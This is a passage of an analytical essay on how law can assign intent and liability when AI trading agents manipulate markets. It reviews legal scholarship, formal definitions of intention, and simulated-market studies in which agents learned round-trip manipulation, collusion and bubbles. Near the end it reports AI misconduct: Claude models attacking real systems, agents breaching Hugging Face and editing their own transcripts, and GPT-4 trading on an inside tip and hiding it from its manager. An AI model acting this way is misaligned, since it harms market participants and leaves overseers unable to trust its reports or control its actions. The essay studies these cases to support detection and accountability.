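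Ayres and Balkin, two law professors at Yale, would stop looking for intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they warn that rules based on intention could let firms escape liability by using software that has none. They would instead judge the people and companies behind the software by objective standards, such as reasonable care. For the fund, this would mean asking what precautions a careful firm would take before letting a profit-seeking agent trade shares whose closing price determines the payout on its futures. Failing to take those precautions seems a fair basis for a fine, but it is a poor basis for prison, which the law normally reserves for people who did more than fail to take care.

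*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the difficulty comes from the mistaken idea that legal intent describes someone's inner life. Courts infer intent from conduct, impute it to companies that have no minds, and use it to decide who should bear the blame. They could treat an agent's conduct as intentional in the same way.

This is a good answer to the objection that software can't have intent because it isn't conscious, but a court would still have to decide what conduct to infer intent from. If a large purchase and a higher price were enough, the bank that bought 200,000 shares to hedge its options would be as guilty as the fund.

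Lawyers also disagree about who should fix the problem. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that agents conflict with a system that depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". He wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to work by trial and error, as they did with cryptocurrency. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, prefers case-by-case enforcement, with higher penalties for misconduct and leniency for firms that tried to prevent it, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*. Critics say this approach leaves firms unsure of the rules, and Lin accepts that regulators would have to publish clear guidance.

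In retail trading, more parties could be to blame. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) raises questions of responsibility and supervision when an assistant starts placing orders on Robinhood. The customer sets the goal, an AI company trains the model, and the broker handles the order. The customer may not understand how the agent trades, and the AI company may not know about the customer's other holdings.

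In the EU, a misleading effect on prices can be manipulation without proof of intent, so the difficulty is more about who is liable and for what. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four ways AI can be involved: as the victim, through unintended side effects, through deliberate misuse by people, and through misconduct it learns by itself. Timber Hill's predictable program in Oslo was arguably a victim, and Gravy was a case of deliberate misuse. For misconduct that AI learns by itself, Azzutti finds that EU prohibitions are uncertain and that liability and enforcement are too fragmented to deter firms. The gap is widest in criminal law, because the EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse covers intentional manipulation.

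### A definition of intention that fits a program

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way that doesn't require a mind. The most precise attempt is by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose an agent takes action a, which causes outcome o. The agent intended o if there is some other action, a′, that would have been at least as good for it if a′ were also guaranteed to cause o. In symbols, with U for whatever the agent values, the condition is

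E[U from a] ≤ E[U from a′, with o guaranteed].

The idea is that an agent doesn't need to act to bring about an outcome it is certain to get anyway. For example, suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

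The same reasoning separates the fund from the bank. Buying 200,000 shares costs each of them $40,000 in price impact. The fund gains $800,000 on its futures. Suppose the bank values the protection at $100,000. A third firm wants the same protection but also holds futures on 200,000 shares, and it gains $80,000 on them when the price closes 40 cents higher.

| | Buys 200,000 shares | Buys nothing | Buys nothing, but the price closes at $50.40 anyway |
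|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | $760,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Bank | $60,000 | $0 | $0 at best |
| Firm with both motives | $140,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

If the price were going to close at $50.40 anyway, the fund would rather not buy, but the bank would still want to. So the fund intended to raise the price, and the bank did not.

The third firm would also still buy, because it needs the protection. But the full definition allows for several reasons at once, since o can be part of a larger set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would do. (It also applies the guarantee only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause the outcome.) If the firm were guaranteed both the higher price and the protection, buying nothing would be worth $180,000, which is more than $140,000. Neither guarantee alone would be enough to stop it buying, so the definition counts both outcomes as intended.

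That result is probably stricter than US manipulation law. The firm would have bought the shares even without the futures, and the higher price may have been only a bonus. Comparing the rushed purchase with a slower one is more informative. Suppose buying gradually, and finishing before the close, would have cost the firm only $4,000. It would then have made $96,000, or $176,000 if the price were guaranteed to close at $50.40. That guarantee alone would have made the slower purchase better, so raising the price was the firm's reason for rushing.

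A related question is what the agent would do if it couldn't affect the settlement price. If the exchange had fixed that price at noon, the fund would have nothing to gain by buying before the close, but the bank would still want its hedge. This question isn't part of the definition, but Ward and colleagues prove a similar result, that an agent can't intend an outcome it believes will be the same whatever it does.

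The agent's intent depends on its beliefs, even if they are mistaken. An agent that wrongly expected its orders to move the price could still have intended to move it. This fits the law on attempted manipulation.

### Side effects the agent foresees

Ashton's definition is closer to how courts reason. An agent directly intended a result if it had a choice of actions, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The agent meets the last condition if it either wanted the result or had other options that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

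The second condition is too broad for trading. The bank could have bought its shares over a whole day and moved the price less, so it would count as having directly intended the rise. Ashton defends the condition by arguing that courts can't observe a defendant's aims and have to infer them from choices. That inference is reasonable for someone who fires a gun at a person's head, but less so for hedgers, who nearly always have a slower option and often have good reason not to use it.

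Criminal law also recognizes oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person doesn't want but knows are practically certain. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), gives a formal definition that doesn't require knowing what the agent values. That would help an investigator when a program's goals are unclear, but oblique intent would not be enough under the CFTC's manipulation test.

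### What the agent may not represent

These definitions are easiest to apply to an agent that predicts the effects of its actions, which "model-free" reinforcement learning programs don't do. The fund's agent might have learned only that buying shares late in the day pays well when the account holds many futures. It would then be profiting from its effect on the price without any representation of the closing price it was about to cause.

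Ward and colleagues give a second version of their definition for cases where nobody can read an agent's beliefs. In this version, an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. The two versions agree if the agent always finds the best strategy, however its environment changes, and switches strategy only when it gains by doing so.

Real programs often fall short of this. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it went past the coin to the end of the level. By the second definition, it had never intended to get the coin, although its designers had rewarded it for doing so. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course for the coin.

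A trading agent could look innocent under the test in the same way. Suppose the exchange announces at noon that the settlement price will be $50.40. An agent that has never encountered such an announcement may ignore it and buy before the close as usual. Because its behaviour did not change, the test finds no intention to raise the price. But if the firm retrained the agent in a simulator where the settlement price was fixed at noon, the purchases would lose money and training would eliminate them. The agent learned to make the purchases because they affect the price, even if it has no representation of that effect.

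Whether this counts as the agent's purpose depends partly on how purpose is defined. It seems closer to purpose than to accident, since the agent would stop making these trades if they no longer moved the price. It still doesn't show that anyone at the firm wanted the price to move.

Language models raise a different problem, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed can also affect its behavior in other ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it is at least as likely that the extra sentence drew the model's attention to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, an agent that is told "the settlement price is already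 fixed" might stop buying because the words "settlement price" remind it of the rules on manipulation.

### Firms that prefer not to look

If liability depends on what people know, a firm can protect itself by knowing less. Suppose the fund tests its agent and discovers that it buys before the close. The fund must then give up the profit or knowingly let the agent continue. If it never runs the test, it keeps the profit and can truthfully say that it did not know about the purchases.

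Courts have a partial answer in wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires someone to believe there is a high probability that the fact is true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Simply failing to test an agent would not be enough. The judge in Thakkar's trial refused prosecutors' request to instruct the jury on wilful blindness, which weakened their case considerably, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. Even where the doctrine applies, it substitutes only for knowledge, and manipulation requires purpose.

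Ashton suggests that an agreed definition of intention for algorithms would make it harder to plead ignorance. If a firm could easily check whether its agent intends to move prices, not checking would start to look deliberate.

Recklessness is a more practical standard, because it depends on whether the firm ignored a known risk. That risk can be larger than it looks when software runs all the time. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of trading manipulatively on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 trading days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

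A warning makes recklessness much easier to prove. Athena received an automated Nasdaq alert that the exchange would report orders that might be intended to manipulate closing prices. Its chief technology officer forwarded the alert to two managers with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose", and the trading continued, as Mayer Brown describes. If the fund received an alert about its agent's purchases and left the agent running, it could no longer claim to be surprised by the strategy, even though nobody there had designed it.

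But recklessness is enough only under some rules, such as Rule 180.1, which also requires deception. A firm that ignored warnings about its agent's decoy orders could therefore be liable for fraud even if no one intended to cancel the orders.

The law is less clear when an agent actually buys shares, because its orders are genuine. The SEC treated Athena's last-second trades as fraud, but Athena settled, so no court tested that theory. In a futures case without deception, the CFTC would have to prove specific intent. A warning to the firm would also help prove that intent, because if the firm then understands that its agent profits by moving the settlement price, and keeps it running for those profits, a court could reasonably infer that the firm now wants the price to move.

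## What learning agents have done in simulated markets

The fund's agent, which learns to buy before the close without being told to, is hypothetical. Researchers have tested whether real programs learn such strategies by training them in simulated markets where prices respond to their orders. In some experiments, the agent had to discover manipulation for itself. Others provide much weaker evidence because the researchers supplied the strategy or gave the agent an extra reward for using it.

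### Round trips that pay

The cleanest test for manipulation uses a market that offers no honest way to make money. In a round trip, a trader starts and ends with no holdings. If the price otherwise moves at random and the trader has no information about where it will go, any expected profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price. In 2004 the economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl defined price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. Their definition doesn't require a second position or proof of intent.

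In July 2026 Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested an agent in a market where such round trips exist. If the agent buys v units at step t (with a negative v for a sale), the price follows

S_t = S_{t−1} + f(v_t) + σξ_t, with f(v) = θ·sign(v)·|v|^δ,

where f is the permanent impact of the trade, σ is volatility and ξ is random noise. The agent trades at S_{t−1} + κv_t, so it also pays a temporary cost that grows with the size of the order. Over T steps its expected cash flow is

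E[X_T] = −[Σ f(v_t) × (v_{t+1} + … + v_T) + κ Σ v_t²],

where the first sum stops at step T − 1.

The κ term is always a cost, but the other term is a gain if the agent buys first, because each purchase raises the price of everything it sells later.

Manipulation is possible here because the impact is concave (δ is less than 1), so doubling a trade less than doubles its effect on the price. Suppose buying one share raises the price by a cent, and impact grows with the square root of the order size. Buying 100 shares one at a time raises the price by $1, but selling all 100 at once lowers it by only ten cents. With linear impact, the sale would lower it by $1. Timber Hill's program in Oslo was an extreme case, since it moved its quotes by about the same amount whatever the size of the trade.

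Selling 100 shares at once also incurs a large temporary cost, which could cancel the profit, but the agent can avoid this by making every trade smaller. Halving every trade cuts the temporary cost by a factor of 4, but cuts the gain from permanent impact by a factor of only 2^(1+δ), or about 2.1 when δ is 0.1. If the trades are small enough, the gain exceeds the cost. With linear impact, both would fall by a factor of 4, so smaller trades wouldn't help, and with the study's values for θ and κ every round trip would lose money.

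### When the agent beat the formula

The agent in this study used two neural networks, one to choose the size of each trade and another to estimate the resulting reward. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price. It could buy or sell up to 15 units at each of 21 steps, and it had to close its position at the end. None of its actions was labelled "manipulate". After 500 rounds of training, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

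Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that knew the correct formula for prices but not the values of θ, κ and δ. That method estimated them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then calculated the best round trip. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test runs, in units of 0.0001. (For the model-based method, it averages 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.)

| Volatility σ | Learning agent, 500 rounds | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders |
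|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11 (could be luck) | −5,942 | −4,082 |

With equal amounts of data, the agent did better than the model-based method at every level of volatility. At the middle level, it did better even when the model-based method had ten times as much data. The model-based method had the correct formula, but that was little help when its parameter estimates were wrong. At the middle level, for example, 500 orders gave an estimate for δ of 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. At the lowest volatility, 5,000 orders gave good enough estimates for the model-based method to do better than the agent.

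At the highest volatility, neither method worked. Even a trader who knew every parameter made no statistically significant profit over 1,000 tests. This is the most realistic row in the table, because the researchers derived its volatility, 0.0168, from that of Microsoft's shares and chose θ and κ to match the ratios found in real large orders. The agent made statistically significant profits only after the researchers cut volatility by more than 80%.

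The reward and the forced closing trade explain much of the strategy's shape. The reward printed in the paper, S_t·v_t − κv_t², counts a purchase as income, so it encourages buying whether or not buying raises the price. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term to make the reward match the cash the agent receives, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end. In this market, that is just as profitable as buying first and selling at the end.

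The agent had to learn to keep its trades small. According to the formula, the best plan with 20 equal purchases and one sale has an expected profit of about 0.0005, the same as the agent's average at the two lower volatilities. The agent found that plan but missed the better ones that spread the sale over several steps.

### Two agents that learn not to compete

Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent traded alone. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two agents in one market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* and found that they learned to trade less aggressively, as members of a cartel would.

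In each period, both agents learn exactly what a new asset is worth and decide how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price using what it has learned from past trading. Some investors ignore news, buying when the price is low and selling when it is high. Each agent's reward is its own trading profit.

Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each share that either agent buys raises the price by one cent. If both buy 400 shares, the price rises by $8, and each agent earns $4 a share, or $1,600. If both buy 300, the price rises by $6, and each earns $1,800. But if one buys 400 while the other buys 300, the first earns $2,000 and the second $1,500. Each agent can therefore gain by buying more, even though both earn less if both do so.

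The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, which here consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade it updates one score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation).

At first the agent tries orders at random. Over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest score.

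The two agents could not communicate or choose an action called "collude". However, the researchers allowed them only 15 order sizes, spread over a range slightly wider than the gap between the cartel order and the competitive one. In the example above, that range would be 290 to 410 shares, so the agents could decide only how much to limit their orders.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market and scored the results from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). When there was little random trading, the agents averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

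The agents sustained this collusion by watching the price. Each agent took a moderate price as a sign that the other had probably held back, so it held back again. When the researchers added an unexpected order that pushed the price far enough, both agents traded aggressively in the next period and, to a lesser degree, in the one after. When the researchers hid the previous price from them, the collusion score fell to zero. That is strong evidence that the agents were holding back because of what they inferred about each other from past prices.

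With a lot of random trading, the agents also learned to trade cautiously, but for a different reason. An agent that places a large buy order loses heavily if the random traders happen to be buying too. It then gives that order a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. If a large order does well by luck, the agent repeats it until the score falls to a realistic level. Large orders are therefore underrated, and each agent benefits from the other's excessive caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

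In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He points out that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say their agents had no agreement or intent. Brown has a point about the law, since Dou and colleagues acknowledge that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. His objection is most convincing for the agents that, through bad luck, failed to learn what was profitable. It is less convincing for agents that respond to a suspicious price by trading aggressively for a while.

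In both cases, prices became less accurate and the market less liquid. Those are the two harms in Kyle and Viswanathan's definition of manipulation, although these agents never push a price away from an asset's value. An exchange would find nothing odd in their orders, because each agent is buying an underpriced asset, only less of it than it could.

### Agents that plan a bubble

In a second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the same three economists let the agents plan by predicting how a trade now would change their opportunities later. The market also contained trend followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited money.

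Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $104. Competing traders would buy until the price was close to $104. The planning agents keep buying together, the trend followers join in, and the price rises to, say, $108. The agents then sell to the trend followers before the price falls back to $104. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, reports that agents reacting only to past results did not behave this way.

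Coordinating a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each agent has an incentive to sell before the other, and if one drops out before a bubble has formed, the other can do little to punish it. The planning agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate version of the price-watching strategy, again with no way to communicate. They converged on bubbles when trend following was strong.

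This study is better evidence than the round-trip experiment that agents can discover manipulation on their own, because no one gave these agents a manipulative action or a bonus for using one. The strategy would also be hard to detect from outside. The agents know real news, so the first part of their buying is ordinary informed trading, and an investigator would have to show at what price it stopped being informed trading.

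### An agent that could post

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave an agent a way to influence prices without trading. The simulation replayed an hour of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on each of five days. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative its next social media post should be. Meta's Llama 3.2, a language model, wrote the post. A second program read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall sentiment.

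Byrd rewarded the agent only for the percentage change in its portfolio's value and didn't tell it what its two choices did. With posting switched on, its average profit per session rose about 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it did better in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to steer the other program with its posts.

The published averages leave some doubt about whether the agent profited by misleading the other program. The agent gained $270 from posting, but the other program lost only about $2.50 more than before, so most of the extra profit must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from the replayed orders, since the traders who placed them can't react when the simulated price changes. It may also have been chance. Profits varied so much between trials that the $270 difference has a standard error of about $200, if the 180 trials in each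 condition were independent.

Byrd also tested the posting agent only on the hours it had trained on. In a separate test without the other program, an agent that could only trade averaged over $500 on its training hour and about $20 on a later half-hour. So it isn't clear that posting would have helped on new data. Still, the design shows that a firm could create this risk just by connecting a profit-seeking agent to a tool for writing, in a market where other programs trade on what they read.

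### Experiments that supplied the strategy

Researchers sometimes build manipulation into the experiment. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They called them the rational arbitrageur, the herd-follower and the manipulator. The "manipulator" earned a bonus for changing its position often, as a rough stand-in for practices such as wash trading, in which someone secretly trades with themselves.

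This agent had the fewest episodes of heavy losses, but they lasted the longest. The researchers compared the agents by eye, using one training run per version. More importantly, the agents traded at recorded prices, so the result is some evidence about the risks of frequent trading but not about manipulation.

An older paper, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), used reinforcement learning to examine spoofing and similar practices. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the researchers defined the honest and manipulative actions in advance, and the agent learned when each was most profitable, given trading costs, penalties and liquidity. Such a study can help a regulator decide how large a fine must be. It can't show that an agent would discover spoofing by itself, though Byrd reports having found in 2022 that a learning agent could do so when other traders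 reacted to the order book.

A 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta is an early example of a learning agent discovering market manipulation. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable of many candidate strategies, alters them at random and repeats the process. In an artificial market with trend followers, the algorithm found a strategy of pushing the price up and then selling.

The earlier study closest to the fund's case concerns a financial benchmark, a published figure that, like a settlement price, determines what other contracts pay. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman first modelled manipulation using traders that followed hand-written rules. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) then added strategies learned by deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse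 in the market but gained much more from the benchmark, which is the pattern of an uneconomic trade. Anyone holding the opposite position in the benchmark would lose.

### What a profit reward is enough to produce

These experiments differ in how much the agent had to discover and in who was there to exploit.

| Experiment | What the agent was rewarded for | Was manipulation a labelled action? | Source of the profit |
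|---|---|---|---|
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Trading proceeds, with the sign reversed in one version | No, but it had to complete a round trip | A price rule with concave impact |
| Dou and colleagues, reacting agents | Trading profit | No, but it could choose only how far to hold back | Random traders and investors who ignore news |
| Dou, planning agents | Trading profit | No | Trend followers |
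| Byrd | Portfolio value | No, but it chose the tone of its posts | Replayed orders and a program that trades on posts |
| Aldridge and colleagues | Return, plus a bonus for frequent trading | The researchers labelled the whole agent | Recorded prices that it could not move |
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Profit after costs and penalties | Yes | An assumed reaction to its orders |

The planning agents are the best evidence that a profit reward alone can lead to manipulation. None of the agents that discovered a manipulative strategy had instructions to do so. If the fund's managers produced every instruction they gave their agent, and no instruction mentioned the closing price, that would be evidence about the managers' intent but very little evidence about whether the agent had learned to move the price.

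A more useful question for the managers is whether manipulation could have raised the agent's reward during training.

The agent may not have learned to manipulate, even if it could have. Tsaknaki and colleagues emphasise that learning does not create opportunities to manipulate where a market offers none, and their agent could not reliably profit in the noisiest market. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained agents in a market with realistic price impact and predictability. The agents behaved broadly like an ideal trader but could still fall well short of its results. An agent that can't find the best honest strategy may also fail to learn profitable manipulation.

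### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein argues that external validity, or whether a result holds outside the experiment, is much less of a concern with trading algorithms than with people. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but algorithms "do not know the difference", so Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

An algorithm based on a table of scores doesn't behave better because a researcher is watching, though a language model might, because it can read about its situation. But external validity also depends on whether the experimental market resembles a real one, and this is a greater worry with learning agents than with people. People bring habits and experience into the laboratory, while a learning agent gets almost everything it knows from the market that researchers built for it. If they include trend followers who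 never learn from their losses, training will favour exploiting them.

Real victims can adapt. A fund that keeps buying at the top of bubbles will lose its investors or change its strategy, and people may stop trusting an account whose posts are always wrong. Byrd suggests replacing the program that reads posts with one that can learn, to see when it starts ignoring them. Dou and colleagues' first study is more realistic in this respect. Its market maker adjusts to what the agents do, and the agents still collude.

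Training time is another difference. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per second of a normal trading day, that would take from three years to more than 8,000 years. The researchers answer that firms train agents in simulators before letting them trade, so the agents do not have to learn in a live market.

That answer works well for a single agent that learns to exploit its own price impact, but less well for collusion, because the two agents in the study learned by trading against each other. Rival firms would normally train their agents separately, in different simulators and against different opponents. Whether agents trained this way would recognise each other's restraint is a separate question, and it matters more to a regulator than how well agents collude after billions of rounds together.

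The researchers chose the price impact, the amount of noise and the victims in these experiments, and the results changed when they varied those choices. A regulator therefore can't use the experiments to estimate what share of trading agents manipulate real markets. Goldstein notes that real trading data is also limited, because researchers can't tell which traders use which algorithms. A firm knows which algorithm its own agent uses. It can build a simulator from the price impact of its past orders and the positions it holds, then check whether the agent manipulates the simulated market.

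## Which tests of an agent's conduct show purpose

A firm that tests its agent in a simulator controls everything the agent encounters. An investigator usually starts with much less, perhaps a burst of buying just before the exchange set a settlement price and a position that gained from the price rise. Trading and business records can help explain why the agent bought, although every pattern in them could have an innocent cause.

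### What the records can show

The quickest check is to compare the position with the firm's documented exposure. The grain merchant could justify selling 2,000 wheat contracts, so a sale of 3,500 would leave 1,500 unexplained. The agent may have sold the extra contracts because it was using yesterday's warehouse figures, or to hedge a risk that nobody had written down. A position that matches the exposure exactly can still be manipulative because of when the contracts were sold. The firm holds the exposure records and a regulator can demand them, but an exchange normally sees them only when the firm applies for an exemption.

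A trader's net exposure to the price that moved is better evidence of innocence than of guilt. A trader that loses from its own price impact has little reason to cause it, but innocent traders can also gain from theirs, like the manufacturer that held futures or anyone who adds to an existing shareholding. An exchange can't calculate net exposure if the trader has positions elsewhere. The firm can, and so can a regulator that has collected all the positions, including private contracts with banks.

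An agent's choice of times and order types is stronger evidence of its purpose if it passed up a cheaper way to trade. The usual innocent reason for doing so is urgency. Index funds also trade heavily at the close, because investors compare their returns with an index calculated from closing prices. A trained agent may also trade late in the day because of a quirk that training never removed. An exchange can see the timing, size and type of every order on its own market, so this evidence is the easiest to collect. Only the firm can show when the need to trade arose and which alternatives the agent considered.

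Investigators can learn more by checking whether the trades depend on the second position. Suppose they collect a year of data and estimate

shares bought before the close = a + b × futures held + c × shares needed for other reasons.

Here b is the number of extra shares an agent buys for each share covered by the futures it owns. A hedger's b should be negative, because it buys shares when it has sold futures and would lose from a rise in the price. The fund's agent has a positive b, since it buys more shares when it already owns more futures. If b is 0.1, an agent that owns futures on 2 million shares buys an extra 200,000 shares. A forecast could produce the same pattern, since an agent that expects good news might buy futures in the morning and shares in the afternoon. Comparing days when the futures expire with other days would help separate the two explanations, because an agent has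 reason to trade on good news on both kinds of day. The firm has all the data for this comparison, while a regulator has to combine records from two markets.

An agent's persistence after a warning is mainly evidence about the people in charge of it. A warning letter from an exchange doesn't change a numerical policy that has finished training, and a language model may not follow a warning for long. In tests published in September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points where the model had been about to act outside its assigned task, and inserted a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns in between.

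A firm that leaves its agent running after a warning has less excuse, though it may maintain that the trades are lawful, as Jane Street does. Both the exchange and the firm should have the warning on file, so its date and wording are rarely in doubt.

### Re-running the agent with one fact changed

In a counterfactual test, investigators re-run the agent with one fact changed to see whether its conduct depended on that fact. They can't do this with a human trader. For the fund's agent, the test would go as follows:

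1. Restore the agent to its state shortly before its first suspicious order, with the same memory, instructions, positions and market data.
2. Run it many times without changing anything, to see how often it makes the purchase.
3. Remove the futures from its account, along with any trace of them in its notes or cash balances, and run it the same number of times.
4. Put the futures back, but fix that day's settlement price at the noon price. The shares keep trading as before.
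5. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the broker that holds the futures, and run it again.
6. Compare the size, timing and type of the orders across all the runs.

The example of the bank that sold one-month call options shows why the test needs both step 3 and step 4. The invented results below give the average number of shares each agent buys in the last ten minutes.

| Change | Fund's agent | Bank's hedging agent |
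|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Derivatives removed | 15,000 | 0 |
| Settlement price fixed at noon | 20,000 | 195,000 |
| Broker renamed | 185,000 | 200,000 |

Removing the derivatives stops both agents from buying, because the bank's options are the reason it needs a hedge. Fixing the settlement price stops only the fund's agent, because the bank still faces a month of risk on its options and its agent keeps buying. If those options expired the same afternoon, fixing the price would remove the bank's risk too. Investigators would then have to let the settlement price vary, but make it independent of the agent's orders.

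Anthropic used this kind of test to investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case a research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, which looked like restraint. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A single run of a trading agent could be just as unrepresentative, whether it looks guilty or innocent.

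The same experiments show why a test should include a change that shouldn't affect the agent's conduct. When Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the model stopped in 14% of runs instead of 5.5%. It stopped in every run when the sentence asserted that the situation was real. If renaming the broker changes an agent's purchases as much as removing its futures does, the test isn't evidence that the futures influenced the purchases.

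A change can also be too weak to show what matters to an agent. With added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11% without them. But at that point in the exercise, it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. It abandoned its original route completely only when its data included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet. Similarly, investigators who made only a subtle change to a trading agent's settlement rules might wrongly conclude that settlement didn't matter to it.

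Researchers have proposed similar methods for car crashes. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) measures how much a car could influence whether it hit a pedestrian, and how close its choices came to the most effective way of causing the collision. If one crash provides too little evidence, the method varies conditions such as how slippery the road is and how cautious the pedestrian is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes this as a loop that ends when there is enough evidence or the number of scenarios reaches a limit.

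The measure of closeness works poorly for trading, because a large purchase just before the market closes is a good way to raise the closing price whether or not the buyer intends to. Varying the conditions works better. Limiting the number of scenarios is also sensible, because an investigator who keeps trying new ones will eventually find one in which the agent looks guilty.

Counterfactual questions can also reveal an honest mistake. In an example from *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), the answers suggested that a car had mistaken a pedestrian for a faster-moving cyclist and thought it had braked enough. Similarly, if a trading agent stops buying once someone corrects its exposure figures, it was probably hedging a loss that the firm didn't face.

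### What the firm has to keep

A firm has to keep four things for such a test to be possible:

- The exact version of the model, with its settings and the software that connects it to the market.
- Everything the agent received, including prices, positions, instructions, messages and its own notes.
- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers for any random choices the agent makes. Without them, investigators can compare averages but can't reproduce the original trades.
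- A record of the market detailed enough to replay, including other traders' orders.

The model version is easy to lose, especially if the firm rents the model from an AI company that later replaces it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the outside evaluator METR could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

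METR also found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a firm should store its logs where the agent can't edit them.

If the agent is gone, investigators have to reason from similar ones. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives an example with agents that nearly always pick up pills of their favourite colour. Half prefer red and half prefer green. After seeing one agent pick up a red pill behind the left door, an observer can be 99.2% sure that it would also have picked red behind the right door. But the observer needs to know in advance what types of agent exist and how common each type is, and nobody has comparable figures for trading agents.

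The test's main weakness is that a replayed market does not react to the agent's orders. Suppose the fund's original purchase raised the share price from $50.00 to $50.40. The recording includes that rise, so the agent sees the price climb as though someone else were buying, even if it buys nothing in the re-run. It may then buy because of the trend, and look as if it never needed the futures as a reason to buy. If the agent does buy, its orders do not raise the price further, which may change its later orders.

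Investigators can partly avoid the problem by comparing only the first few orders, before the replay and the real market would have diverged much. Longer comparisons need a simulator in which prices respond to the agent's orders, and the results depend on the assumed price impact. A difference that persists across the plausible range of price impacts is more convincing than one that appears at a single value. Anthropic faced a similar problem in its longer re-runs, where another Claude model made up the responses of the outside systems. It warned that the invented responses might have led to unrepresentative behaviour.

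### Written plans, reports and explanations

A language-model agent may leave written evidence of its purpose, but some of that text is much more trustworthy than the rest. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors, GPT-4 played an investment manager at a fictional firm and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It often traded on the tip and then hid the tip from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. A supervisor who relied on the agent's reports would have missed the insider trading.

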